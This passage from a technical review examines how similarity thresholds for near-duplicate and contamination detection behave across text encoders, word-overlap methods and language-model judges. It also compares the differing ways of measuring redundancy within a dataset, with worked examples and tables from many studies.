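- A sigmoid, g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), has two parameters. One sets how far to stretch the encoder's band of scores and the other sets where the band's centre falls.
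- Beta calibration has three parameters, so the curve can rise at different rates near the top and the bottom.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase of any shape, which can turn slightly different cosines into ties.

On the test pairs, precision at a threshold of 0.8 rose from 29.0–73.4% to 78.9–85.9%, whichever function Tacheny used. The average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. Some gap remains because any two of these encoders order two pairs differently in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, and an increasing function cannot change the order of an encoder's scores. The sigmoid stays below 1 even for a cosine of 1, and none of its scores on the test pairs reached 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore flag none of these pairs, which makes the sigmoid a poor choice for finding near-identical text.

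The calibrated values did not carry over to other human ratings. Tacheny applied the same functions to two datasets whose raters had judged relatedness, SICK-R (9,927 pairs) and STR-2022 (5,231 pairs), and the calibrated scores were too low. After calibration, the average error between score and rating was at most 0.039 on the original benchmark, but 0.064 to 0.111 on SICK-R and 0.079 to 0.140 on STR-2022. For the three encoders whose raw cosines were already close to the human scale, calibration made the fit worse. The encoders stayed comparable with one another, with average gaps of at most 0.085. Tacheny suspects that the different rating instructions caused the errors, but the sentences also differed, so the experiment can't separate the causes.

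The precision figures are also higher than someone removing duplicates should expect. Nearly a quarter of the benchmark's pairs are similar, a far larger share than in a search that compares every item with every other. In the newspaper test set of Silcock and colleagues, only about one pair in 1,800 is a real copy.

Software defaults hide the fact that a threshold's meaning depends on the encoder. Minish's deduplication tool, *semhash*, by default removes a text if its similarity to another exceeds 0.9, and users can substitute their own encoder. Keeping the 0.9 threshold with a different encoder changes the definition of a duplicate. Minish reports that the default worked fine in its experiments but tells users to check it on their own data.

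### Negation

Calibration can't help when the encoder ranks the wrong pair higher, and negation often causes this. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 for similarity. Eight of nine encoders gave a higher score to the first sentence paired with its negation, and the ninth scored the two pairs equally. One of the eight scored the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

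Cao then used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair in the benchmark's training split. Across ten encoders, the cosine similarity between a sentence and its negation was always between 0.6 and 1. Where people had rated the similarity of the original pair between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher than the paired sentence about half the time. Where they had rated it above 0.8, the paired sentence scored higher in 77.25% of cases. In nearly a quarter of cases, then, a close paraphrase scored no higher than the negation, so a threshold low enough to match the paraphrase would also match the negation.

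A single "not" has even less effect on the score in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants. Adding the harmless words "very well" lowered the cosine similarity with the original to 0.96, while negating the sentence lowered it only to 0.98.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 encoders on more than 275 languages. It changed one detail in each of a set of English texts, then checked whether the encoders scored a translation of the original as closer to the original than to the altered version. Negation was the easiest change to detect in all three of its collections. Encoders did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced it with a broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin". Accuracy was also about 15% to 16% lower on average for paragraphs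 than for single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

The results of Cao and of Michail and colleagues are compatible. In the translation test, the original and the altered text differ in one detail, so a model can pass even if "not" changes the vector only slightly. Cao's test compares a negation with a paraphrase that uses different words, and the change of wording often lowers the similarity score more than the reversal of meaning does. Deduplication is closer to Cao's test, because a single threshold has to count paraphrases as duplicates but not negations.

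Cao's proposed fix gives more weight to the positions in the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations. It needs no retraining, but Cao would use it only for tasks where negation matters, since other tasks depend more on topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders further on examples of negation and hedging that a language model wrote. A dataset builder can also work around the encoder's weakness with a simple rule. Wang and colleagues, for example, treat two items as different if one contains an added "not" or a different number.

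### Numbers and units

That rule also keeps template siblings apart. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether encoders take account of numbers, using 1,000 financial questions with two candidate answers each. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the candidates were "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and the same sentence with 5%. An encoder passed if the correct answer had the higher cosine with the question. Across 13 encoders and several number formats, the average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models scored 56%, and older designs scored 51%. This test is harder than a duplicate search because the encoder must work out that 20 is "over 15", so an encoder could fail it and still place the two answers some distance apart.

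Opitz and Michail embedded short phrases such as "2 meters", "2.5 meters" and "7 meters", and tested whether quantities closer in size had higher cosine similarity. The tests covered length, mass, volume and time, over ranges that included negative numbers and scientific notation. The average encoder ordered 68% of the comparisons correctly and the best one 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The average rank correlation was 35.8 and the best 50.3, where 100 is perfect. Two popular encoders rated 2.5 meters as more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. Newer and larger encoders had no clear advantage.

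The likely reason is spelling. Opitz and Michail drew 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared the cosines with how few edits turn one number's text into the other's and with how close the numbers are in value. For 19 of the 24 encoders, the cosine correlated more strongly with spelling than with value. The most extreme case was Google's embeddinggemma-300m, with a correlation of 51.6 for spelling and 3.3 for value.

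Opitz and Michail tested whether the vectors contain information that is not reflected in the cosine. They fitted a regression that gives each position in the vector its own weight. Unlike Tacheny's functions, this regression can change the order of pairs. On phrases not used in the fitting, it raised the average correlation by only 3 points, from 33.4 to 36.4, and no encoder got above 52.

Equivalent quantities in different units, such as "1 meter" and "100 centimeters", should have a cosine near 1, but in the same experiments it was often well below that and varied with the quantity. An embedding threshold can therefore merge two numerical exercises that have different answers, and it can miss the same exercise with the units converted. The phrases in these experiments are only a few words long. In a full question, where the number is one token among many, changing it presumably moves the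 vector even less.

### Shared wording, different questions

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces RedundantQA, a test set that separates similar wording from similar content. Each group of questions starts with a reference question, such as "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?" Two "true-similar" questions ask for the same fact in other words ("Which process produces ATP from sugar molecules?"). Two "false-similar" questions reuse the wording but ask something else ("What process stores glucose in cells?").

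They wrote three sets by hand for each of four subjects and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, generate 100 more per subject. The same model then checked that the true-similar questions had the same answer as the reference question and that the false-similar ones did not. After expert review, 255 sets remained. The table gives the share of each kind of pair that a method identified as similar, which should be high for true-similar pairs and low for false-similar ones.

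| Method | True-similar pairs | False-similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity on two-word shingles | 4.5% | 53.7% |
| MiniLM embeddings of the question | 54.1% | 21.1% |
| gte-Qwen2 embeddings of the question | 26.9% | 33.5% |
| Phi-3 embeddings of the question | 22.7% | 45.5% |
| Phi-3 embeddings of question and answer | 52.9% | 20.2% |
| Predictive similarity | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Word overlap did worst, as expected on a set designed to defeat it. More surprisingly, two of the embedding methods also picked more false matches than true ones. The small encoder MiniLM beat gte-Qwen2, which comes from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Even MiniLM's results varied by subject. In popular culture it identified 62.5% of the true-similar pairs and 5.6% of the false-similar ones, but in economics it identified 24.3% and 51.4%. An economics distractor may change only the last two words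 of a question, as when a question about the effect of government spending on aggregate demand becomes one about its effect on government debt.

Adding the answer to the text more than doubled Phi-3's share of true matches and more than halved its share of false ones. This change is easy to make for any dataset that comes with answers. It works especially well on RedundantQA because the dataset is built so that questions in a true-similar pair have the same answer and those in a false-similar pair have different ones. This design also favours predictive similarity, the method that Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose. It compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens as it goes through the correct answer to each question. The method might correctly separate two template siblings because their answers differ, but it could also score two unrelated questions as similar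 if both have the answer "George Washington". RedundantQA does not include such pairs.

### Embeddings and word overlap on the same copies

RedundantQA is an artificial test of paraphrase. Among these studies, the most thorough comparison on naturally occurring copies uses NEWS-COPY, a set of 27,210 American newspaper articles from 1920 to 1977 that Silcock and colleagues released in 2022. Local papers shortened or edited many stories from news agencies, and the software that turned the scanned pages into text added errors. Annotators checked every front-page article from 973 newspapers on four days. Papers printed a news story within a few days of its release, so the annotators could find all of its copies, which is rarely possible in a large collection.

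Two articles count as copies if they come from the same original article, no matter how much an editor cut. Separate reports of the same event and updated versions of a story do not count.

The copies share little text. On average, two of them have a Jaccard similarity of 30% on three-word shingles and 23% on five-word shingles, and 19% of the pairs have no run of ten words in common. A threshold of 80% on shingle similarity would miss nearly all such pairs. Silcock and colleagues therefore tuned each method's threshold on one day's articles and tested it on other days. They scored the resulting groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 if a method's groups match the annotators' exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

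| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf encoder | 70 |
| MinHash | 73.7 |
| Jaccard similarity on three-word shingles | 75.0 |
| Encoder trained on newspaper copies | 91.5 |
| Trained encoder, then a second model that checks close pairs | 93.7 |

On NEWS-COPY, embeddings did best by a wide margin, but only after training on this kind of copy. The off-the-shelf encoder, which its developers had trained on more than a billion sentence pairs for similarity of meaning, did worse than counting shingles. That makes sense, since two reporters' accounts of one event are close in meaning but are not copies. On RedundantQA, MiniLM did far better than shingles, because duplicates there are questions that ask for the same fact. These encoders date from 2022 or earlier. A current one might score higher on NEWS-COPY without extra training, but it would still have to distinguish a copy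 from another article on the same event.

Silcock and colleagues ran their encoder, unchanged, on about 13 million online news articles from the web corpus C4. It found 323,913 groups of duplicates, while a MinHash search found 30,844. In a sample of 50 groups that only the encoder had found, 20% were false, often because one article was an update of another. Among the MinHash-only duplicates they checked, 44% were false. The tenfold difference partly reflects a strict setting for MinHash, ten-word shingles with a threshold of 0.8. They had first tried the looser settings from the newspaper test, which flagged 40 times as many pairs as the encoder, many of them false.

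Scoring with embeddings takes longer than MinHash, though the time was already manageable in 2022. On 10 million newspaper articles, the encoder took 11 hours and 45 minutes on a single GPU, nearly nine hours of which went to computing the vectors. MinHash took 3 hours and 40 minutes, mostly on a CPU. The checking model in the last row of the table is slower still because it processes the two texts of a pair together, so it can't store one vector per article and reuse it. Silcock and colleagues therefore ran it only on pairs that passed the encoder's cosine cutoff of 0.92, a value they chose for their own encoder on their own labelled articles.

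## Choosing and checking a threshold

A threshold such as Silcock and colleagues' 0.92 can produce false positives, which are flagged pairs whose texts are distinct, and false negatives, which are duplicates it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Which error is worse depends on what the dataset builder does with flagged examples, so one project may need several thresholds.

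### What each mistake costs

When the aim is to clean training data, a false negative leaves a second copy of a text, which wastes some computing time and makes the model a little more likely to reproduce that text word for word. A false positive deletes a text that the model could have learned from. Losing one text in millions hardly matters, but the distinct texts with the highest scores are often built from the same template, so a low threshold can strip a maths dataset of exercises that practise one method with different numbers.

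If the aim is to protect a test set, a false negative does more harm than a false positive. The test question stays in the training data, perhaps with its answer, and this can't be detected from the benchmark score. A false positive removes only one training text, so a lower threshold makes sense.

Reflection followed this reasoning when it selected tasks for the last stage of training its Beam model. On its seven-character Jaccard score, the threshold was 0.95 between two training tasks and 0.80 when either one belonged to an evaluation. Many template siblings score between these two thresholds. A 200-character question in which no run of seven characters repeats has 194 such runs, and changing one digit in the middle alters seven of them. The two versions then share 187 of 201 distinct runs and score 0.93. Both can stay as training tasks, but the altered one must be removed if the original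 is a test question. In a similar question of 500 characters, the same change gives a score of 0.97, so the siblings count as copies even at the 0.95 threshold.

For the web-scale data in the first stage, Reflection put recall and speed first and accepted some false positives. It still had 23.8 trillion tokens to train on.

When a test item matches training documents, removing the item sometimes discards less data than removing the documents. *Hubble* (2025) documents a set of models for studying memorisation, whose developers needed to know exactly how often certain texts occur in the training data. Many of their test items were so short that removing every matching training document would have discarded too much, so they instead dropped the test items that occurred word for word in the corpus. However, a smaller test gives a less certain score. Cutting 500 questions to 400 raises the standard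 error by about 12%, with no benefit if the 100 deleted questions did not actually duplicate training text.

The choice of threshold also depends on whether someone will read the matches or only count them. *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (2025), a survey of methods for finding borrowed passages in texts, recommends a lenient threshold for scholars who will read each match. It recommends a strict one for those who will use the matches in statistics, because no reader will remove the false ones.

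### Why most flagged pairs can be false

A rule can be right about nearly every pair and still produce mostly false alarms. A dataset of 1,000 items forms 499,500 pairs. Suppose 100 of these are true duplicates, and a rule catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. It flags 95 true pairs and about 499 false ones, so its precision is 16%. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

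where π is the share of true duplicates among all pairs, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of distinct pairs that the rule flags. Here π is only 0.0002. To reach a precision of 90% with the same recall, the rule could wrongly flag no more than about one distinct pair in 47,000.

Larger datasets make this worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. With 10,000 items and 1,000 true duplicate pairs, the same rule has a precision of 1.9%.

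*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that the New York Times built for about 2.7 million pages released by the US Justice Department. The tool marks repeated pages so that reporters can concentrate on new material. It compares each page only with its nearest neighbour, which skips most pairs that are very unlikely to match. The score is the average of the cosine of the two text embeddings, the cosine of the two image fingerprints, and a constant 1, so a score of 0.92 means that the two cosines average 0.88. One person labelled a sample of 400 pairs, leaving out those that were impossible to judge, such as fully redacted pages.

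| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.92 (the one in use) | 28% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 100% |

At 0.80 the rule flags 99.9% of all pages, so its precision of 8% is just the share of pages that have a real duplicate. The developers chose 0.92 during the investigation, guided by reporters' reactions, and deliberately favoured recall. Nguyen and colleagues add that many false matches were useful to reporters because they revealed shared forms or types of record. That defence is less convincing for their sample query, which leaves flagged pages out of the results, so a false match can hide a page that is not a duplicate.

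### Conventional numbers and labelled pairs

Some dataset builders choose a threshold by convention. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates altered versions of benchmark questions, uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85 on the grounds that the field widely recognises it, citing work from as early as 2003. But no threshold can be standard for embeddings in general, since Tacheny found the same threshold far more precise with one encoder than with another.

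Suitable thresholds differ even more between kinds of score, as an older experiment shows. Cann, Dennes and colleagues (2022), in *Using Semantic Similarity and Text Embedding to Measure the Social Media Echo*, looked for tweets that echoed press releases from environmental groups. They took 40 press releases and, for each, 24 tweets spread evenly over six bands of embedding similarity between 0.5 and 0.8. Two people labelled each of the 960 pairs as similar or not, and sharing a general topic was not enough to count as similar. The researchers then tried a range of thresholds on three scores and compared the decisions with the labels.

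The embedding score agreed best with the labels at a threshold of about 0.7. The comparable thresholds were 0.2 for TF-IDF and 0.08 for Jaccard similarity. No pair in the sample scored above 0.495 on TF-IDF or 0.264 on Jaccard, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged nothing with either. These three values are unsuitable for reuse today because the encoder dates from 2021 and "similar" is a looser label than "duplicate".

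Choosing pairs to label from each band of similarity is a sensible way to save work, because a purely random sample would contain almost no duplicates. But it raises the share of true matches in the sample. About a quarter of the pairs that Cann and colleagues labelled were similar, presumably a far larger share than among all pairs of tweets from those weeks. The best threshold for the full set would therefore probably be higher.

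Weighting each labelled pair by the number of pairs it represents corrects for uneven sampling across similarity bands. Nguyen and colleagues labelled 150 of the 547,899 pairs between 0.92 and 0.97, and 60 of the 82,417 pairs above 0.97. Each label therefore represents about 3,650 pairs in the lower band and about 1,370 in the upper band. Without the weighting, their estimate of precision at 0.92 would have been about 34% instead of 28%.

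### Reading pairs near the boundary

Without labels, a builder can sort the pairs by score and look at those on either side of a proposed threshold. *FineVision* (2025), a collection of images and text for training, settled on a cosine similarity of 0.95 this way. The threshold was a compromise, because there were false matches just above it, such as charts drawn from the same template with different numbers, and true matches among hand drawings just below it.

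A dataset builder can also choose a threshold by starting with a type of pair it must catch. With the encoder in *CREDENCE*, "X said Y" and "According to X, Y" score 0.93 to 0.95, so the paper's threshold of 0.92 catches these pairs, but a threshold of 0.95 would miss most of them.

The right threshold also depends on subject matter. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) covers a language model for computer security, a field whose texts share so much vocabulary that unrelated ones get high similarity scores. Its developers raised their threshold to 0.8 and had a language model check some of the matches to see how often those in each score range were real overlaps.

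A handful of pairs is too few to check a threshold. If 20 pairs just above it all turn out to be duplicates, up to 14% of the pairs in that range could still be false matches, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 pairs with no false matches. Reading pairs near the threshold also misses duplicates that score far below it, such as a paraphrase that scores 0.6.

### A plateau in the number of approved pairs

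Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, propose a method that needs no labels. They looked for functions, the named building blocks of a program, that the control software of one household appliance could borrow from another. A pair of functions has to pass fixed checks:

- Both use some of the same hardware, or neither uses any.
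- Both take the same number of inputs.
- Both call some of the same helper functions, or neither calls any.

A further check, on branching, never rejects a pair. The threshold for each of eight encoders is the highest of 200 candidates, ranging from the lowest score to the highest, that still keeps every pair that passes the checks.

Raising the threshold only removes pairs, so the count as the paper defines it can't rise, though the paper says it rises, levels off and then falls. The count starts at its maximum, with every pair that passes the checks, and first drops when the threshold goes above the lowest score among them. The method therefore returns that lowest score, to within one step of the search, so one wrongly approved pair with a low score would be enough to make the threshold too low.

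The method keeps every approved pair but does not control precision. Across the eight encoders, 4,815 pairs reached the threshold and only 128 of them (2.7%) passed the checks. One function that reads an input and another that switches an output had a similarity score of 0.960. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.528 to 0.915, depending on the encoder. They may work well enough as a first filter if something else then examines each pair.

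### Retrieving candidates, then judging each pair

Many developers now set the similarity threshold low so that it misses few matches, then pass each pair above it to a judge, usually a language model that reads both texts. For *IronLLM* (2026), a family of small language models, the developers compared training instructions with benchmark questions, gave every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a language-model judge, and then had people inspect the results.

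Xin (2026, *What Should We Remove?*) tested this approach against plain thresholds on sixteen open training sets of maths problems and six benchmarks. The 1.67 million training items and 1,949 test questions form about 3.3 billion pairs, which Xin narrowed to 21,796 candidates using word overlap and embeddings. Two reviewers labelled 594 of these without seeing the scores or each other's labels, and agreed on 89.4%. A training item counted as contamination if it restated the test problem in other words or gave away its solution, but not if it followed the same template with a different answer.

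Before seeing any labels, Xin chose five cosine thresholds to test and planned to use the lowest one with at least 90% precision on one part of the labelled pairs. Pairs that the reviewers could not decide would count as errors. None of the five thresholds reached 90%. The table gives results for the other part, which came from different training collections and test questions. Its precision figures exclude undecided pairs, and its recall figures cover only duplicates among the candidates.

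| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or word overlap | 70% | 30% |
| Either of these, or cosine ≥ 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Either of these, or cosine ≥ 0.85 | 28% | 97% |
| Either of these, or cosine ≥ 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Either of these, or cosine ≥ 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Either of these, or cosine ≥ 0.98 | 70% | 30% |
| Retrieval, then a language-model judge | 98% | 98% |

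No threshold passed, partly because Xin made every cosine rule also remove whatever word overlap flags. In the part of the data used to choose a threshold, word overlap alone produced 285 false flags (after weighting), and there were only about 235 true matches in total. Even adding a perfect embedding score could not have raised precision above 45%. The experiment therefore can't show how well a high cosine threshold would do without the word-overlap rule.

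A low similarity threshold can remove many examples that aren't duplicates. Xin took 80 training items that had at least one candidate match and had reviewers label every match of each item, since an item with one false match may also have a genuine one. A cosine threshold of 0.80 would remove 59 of the 80 items, 52 of which matched only distinct problems. The rule with a judge would remove six items, and none of these removals was clearly wrong, though one was undecided. With only six cases, the real error rate could still be considerable.

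How much 52 wrong removals out of 59 matter depends on the purpose. Over all sixteen collections, the 0.80 rule removes 16,067 items, less than 1% of the data, and catches nearly all the contamination among the candidates. A developer who cares only about protecting the benchmarks might accept that, although Xin trained no models and so can't say how losing those items affects a model. As a count of contaminated items, 16,067 would be far too high, since the rule with a judge removes only 1,314.

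### How much to trust the judge

When a language model judges which pairs are duplicates, the hard decision is what instructions to give it rather than where to set a threshold. Spiesberger and colleagues used such a judge to check how well cosine similarity identifies semantic duplicates of programming problems in the training data of Olmo 3. For two benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems), they drew random samples of 100 from the 0.1% of matches with the highest cosine similarity, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair. The share of true duplicates was near zero at the low end of these matches and roughly 60% to 85% above a cosine of 0.8, with a fair number of non-duplicates even at the highest similarities.

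The sample excludes the other 99.9% of matches, so the curve can't show how many duplicates score lower. The researchers found a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems when they judged only each problem's closest match, and for 77.5% when they judged the closest 100.

The definition of a duplicate now depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. For MBPP, the instructions use the researchers' general definition, that solving the training task must be enough to solve the test task. The standard for CodeForces is much looser. The judge also marks problems that share a key insight, and for selected matches it uses a final prompt to decide whether the training problem supplies an insight that a major part of the test problem needs. In Xin's study, the judge labeled variants of a problem separately and did not treat them as contamination, so the two studies could classify the same pair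 differently.

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled pairs by hand, 23 of each kind for CodeForces and 20 of each kind for MBPP (except exact copies, of which they had only one). They then had the judge label every pair ten times. The table gives the share of answers in which the judge mistook a duplicate for a non-duplicate or the reverse.

| Hand label | Duplicate? | Wrong, CodeForces | Wrong, MBPP |
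|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical wording | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Same task, other words | Yes | 0% | 3.5% |
| Training problem includes the test problem | Yes | 30.4% | 16.5% |
| Training problem covers only part of the test problem | No | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Shared technique only | No | 0% | not used |
| Unrelated | No | 0% | 4.5% |

Most of the judge's errors are misses, so the researchers conclude that their counts of duplicates are too low. That is plausible where duplicates are common. The judge labelled 40% of the top MBPP matches as duplicates. If it misses about 10% of true duplicates and wrongly accepts 4.5% of non-duplicates, then in 100 such pairs it misses about four duplicates and wrongly adds about three. At the low end of the curve, where almost no pair is a duplicate, it would wrongly add four or five per 100 and miss almost none. If the judge labels a few per cent of pairs there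 as duplicates, all of those labels could be errors.

A judge with these MBPP error rates still needs the similarity rule to filter pairs first. In the earlier example, the rule flagged 95 true pairs and 499 false ones. If the false ones were all unrelated, the judge would keep about 86 of the true pairs and 22 of the false ones, raising precision from 16% to 79% and lowering recall from 95% to about 86%. If the judge read all 499,500 pairs instead, it would accept more than 22,000 unrelated ones, and precision would be 0.4%.

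Spiesberger and colleagues suggest replacing similarity thresholds with a small, openly released model trained to recognise semantic duplicates. As a first step, they trained two open models on the judge's labels. On held-out pairs, a quarter of which were duplicates, the MBPP model had a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 89.3%, and the CodeForces model had 97.3% and 83.6%. If the judge also labelled these pairs, as the description suggests, the figures measure agreement with the judge, including on pairs it labelled wrongly. Precision would also be lower in a search where duplicates are rarer. If 9% of the pairs were duplicates, as in the training data, the MBPP model's precision would be about 93% at the same false-positive rate.

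## Repetition inside one dataset

After deciding which pairs count as repeats, dataset builders usually want a single figure for how repetitive the dataset is. They can calculate it from the pairs in several ways, and people call nearly all of these methods "redundancy". For the same five items, they can give 30%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

### Several measures under one name

An invented dataset has five items, A to E. A and B score 0.93, B and C score 0.92, C and D score 0.91, and every other pair scores below 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 flags A–B, B–C and C–D.

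| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs as a share of all pairs | 3 of 10 pairs | 30% |
| Items with at least one partner | A, B, C and D | 80% |
| Items lost when the builder keeps one per duplicate group | three of A, B, C and D | 60% |
| Items lost when the builder checks each item against those already kept | B and D | 40% |

The flagged pairs link A to B, B to C and C to D, so these four examples form one duplicate group, and keeping one of them means deleting three. Checking the examples in order, and deleting each one that matches an example already kept, removes only two. A stays, and B is deleted because it matches A. C stays because the only earlier example it matches is B, which has already been deleted. D is deleted because it matches C, and E stays.

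"Redundancy rate" usually means the share of items with a partner, which overstates how much a clean-up would delete. In a dataset of 500 questions that each appear twice, every item has a partner, but deleting the extra copies removes only half the items. Only 0.1% of the pairs in that dataset are flagged (500 of 499,500), and this share looks tiny for almost any large dataset.

Small differences in procedure also change the result. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe EssenceBench, a method for shrinking benchmarks that begins by checking the items in order. Their formula compares each item with every earlier one, including those already discarded. On the five items, it removes C because of B and D because of C, so the loss is 60% instead of 40%. They write that the first item encountered in a redundant pair always stays, but the formula removes B even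 though B comes before C.

Which examples are kept also depends on their order in the file. If the dataset held only A, B and C, a check that started with A would keep A and C, while one that started with B would keep only B. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) groups hospital notes by similarity, and its groups also depend on the order of the documents.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also define redundancy without a threshold, as the average embedding similarity of all pairs. If the seven unflagged pairs all scored 0.5, the five items would average 0.63. This measure hardly responds to copies. If the copies in the 1,000-item dataset score 1 and all other pairs score 0.5, the copies raise the average only from 0.5 to 0.5005. The average mostly reflects how alike the questions are in general, for instance because they are all about school maths. The paper illustrates redundancy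 in popular benchmarks with ten random questions from each, which is far too few to find copies. Even if every question in a 10,000-question benchmark appeared twice, ten random questions would have less than a 1% chance of including both copies of the same question.

Sampling also lowers the measured share of items that have a near-copy. If each repeated item has exactly one near-copy, a random half of the dataset will include a sampled item's near-copy only about half the time, so the measured rate is about half the true one. This effect also makes it hard to compare rates from datasets of very different sizes.

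Even with one definition and one dataset, the rate depends on the similarity score. *SCARV* (2026), a paper on ranking training examples by importance, reports that 2.6% of examples in QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora, had at least one partner when compared with TF-IDF, 6.1% with runs of characters and 6.5% with sentence embeddings. The embedding search found 74 groups with an average of 2.65 members, which implies a sample of about 3,000 examples. The full QQP training set is more than a hundred times larger and would probably have a higher rate.

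### Chains of similar items

Grouping puts A and D together even though their own score is below the threshold, perhaps far below it. Statisticians call this single-linkage clustering, and *Clustering* (2022) says it has a "bad reputation" for chaining. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates the problem with a series of pictures in which a cat gradually turns into a dog. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the next, so there is no obvious place to cut the series. A builder who keeps one item per group would lose the cat or the dog.

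Chains can become very long when a builder uses more than one kind of link. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, examined six collections of instructions and other procedural texts. They linked passages first by identical or near-identical text (a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85 on three-word shingles), then by shared document, and then by either. The table gives the share of all passages in the largest group.

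| Collection | Near-identical text | Same document | Either link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

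If two documents share a sentence such as "Contact your local office", that sentence connects every passage in one document to every passage in the other, so a few stock sentences can connect hundreds of documents.

Zheng and Xu summarise the effect with an effective number of groups, 1/Σp², where p is each group's share of the items. It equals the ordinary count when all groups are the same size, and approaches 1 when one group contains nearly all the items. In Doc2Dial it was 2,288 with text links alone and 325 with document links alone. With both kinds of link it was 1.02, although there were still 18 groups.

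Both kinds of link are reasonable, since near-copies and passages from one document should stay in the same split. But a group that contains 98.8% of the data can't be divided, so the rule leaves almost nothing to test on. We can't tell from the six collections how common this is, because Zheng and Xu already knew when they chose MyFixit that it would collapse. They also could not show that shared sentences were the cause, since the two collections with the most links between documents also had the most links overall.

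*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), on finding records that refer to the same person, compares several stricter ways to form groups. One lets an item join a group only if it has a direct link to the item at the group's centre. Applied to the five-item example from the highest score down, this method groups A with B and C with D, so the builder deletes two items instead of three. Another method removes the weakest link in a group, here C–D, and repeats this until the two least similar members are close enough.

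These methods prevent long chains by leaving some flagged pairs in different groups. Centre-based grouping separates B and C even though they score 0.92. This does little harm when the aim is to delete repeats, because it only leaves an extra item in the dataset. It matters more when the groups determine the splits, because B could go into the training data and C into the test set.

### Near-copies from the same source

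The meaning of a redundancy rate can also depend on where the matching examples come from, which the rate doesn't show. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied descriptions of software tools. A language model that can use tools reads a name and a short description for each one, and many tools now reach models through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the standard's public registry and tried to start each one. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, and Afsar compared their descriptions with those in two benchmarks of tool use, BFCL v4 and UltraTool.

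After removing exact copies from each collection, Afsar computed TF-IDF cosines and counted the tools with at least one partner at each threshold.

| | Real servers | BFCL v4 | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool records in the raw data | 2,766 | 8,726 | 14,084 |
| Exact copies beyond the first | 0.4% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Distinct tools | 2,756 | 2,724 | 2,032 |
| With a partner at 0.70 | 2.8% | 16.7% | 0.3% |
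| With a partner at 0.80 | 1.1% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| With a partner at 0.85 | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| With a partner at 0.90 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| With a partner from another source at 0.70 | 0.0% | 16.4% | 0.3% |

A benchmark may list the same tool with every task that could use it, so the large number of exact copies does not mean that the tasks repeat. However, any statistic computed on the raw files mostly measures this reuse. An earlier version of Afsar's analysis removed copies within each file but not across files, which inflated one figure by fourteen points.

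The table also mixes two definitions of redundancy. The exact-copy figure is the share of tools removed when one copy of each is kept, while the near-copy figures include every tool that has a near-copy. The ten surplus copies among the real tools could involve from 11 to 20 tools.

At a threshold of 0.70, BFCL's rate is about six times that of real tools. Afsar then counted only partners from a different source, meaning another server for the real tools and another task for the benchmarks. The rate for real tools fell to zero at every threshold, because all their near-copies were in the same server. One project often has several tools that list, fetch and create the same kind of object, with similar descriptions. BFCL's rate at 0.70 fell only from 16.7% to 16.4%. Its near-copies are mostly in tasks that the benchmark presents as separate, which is a problem for anyone who counts each task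 as new evidence.

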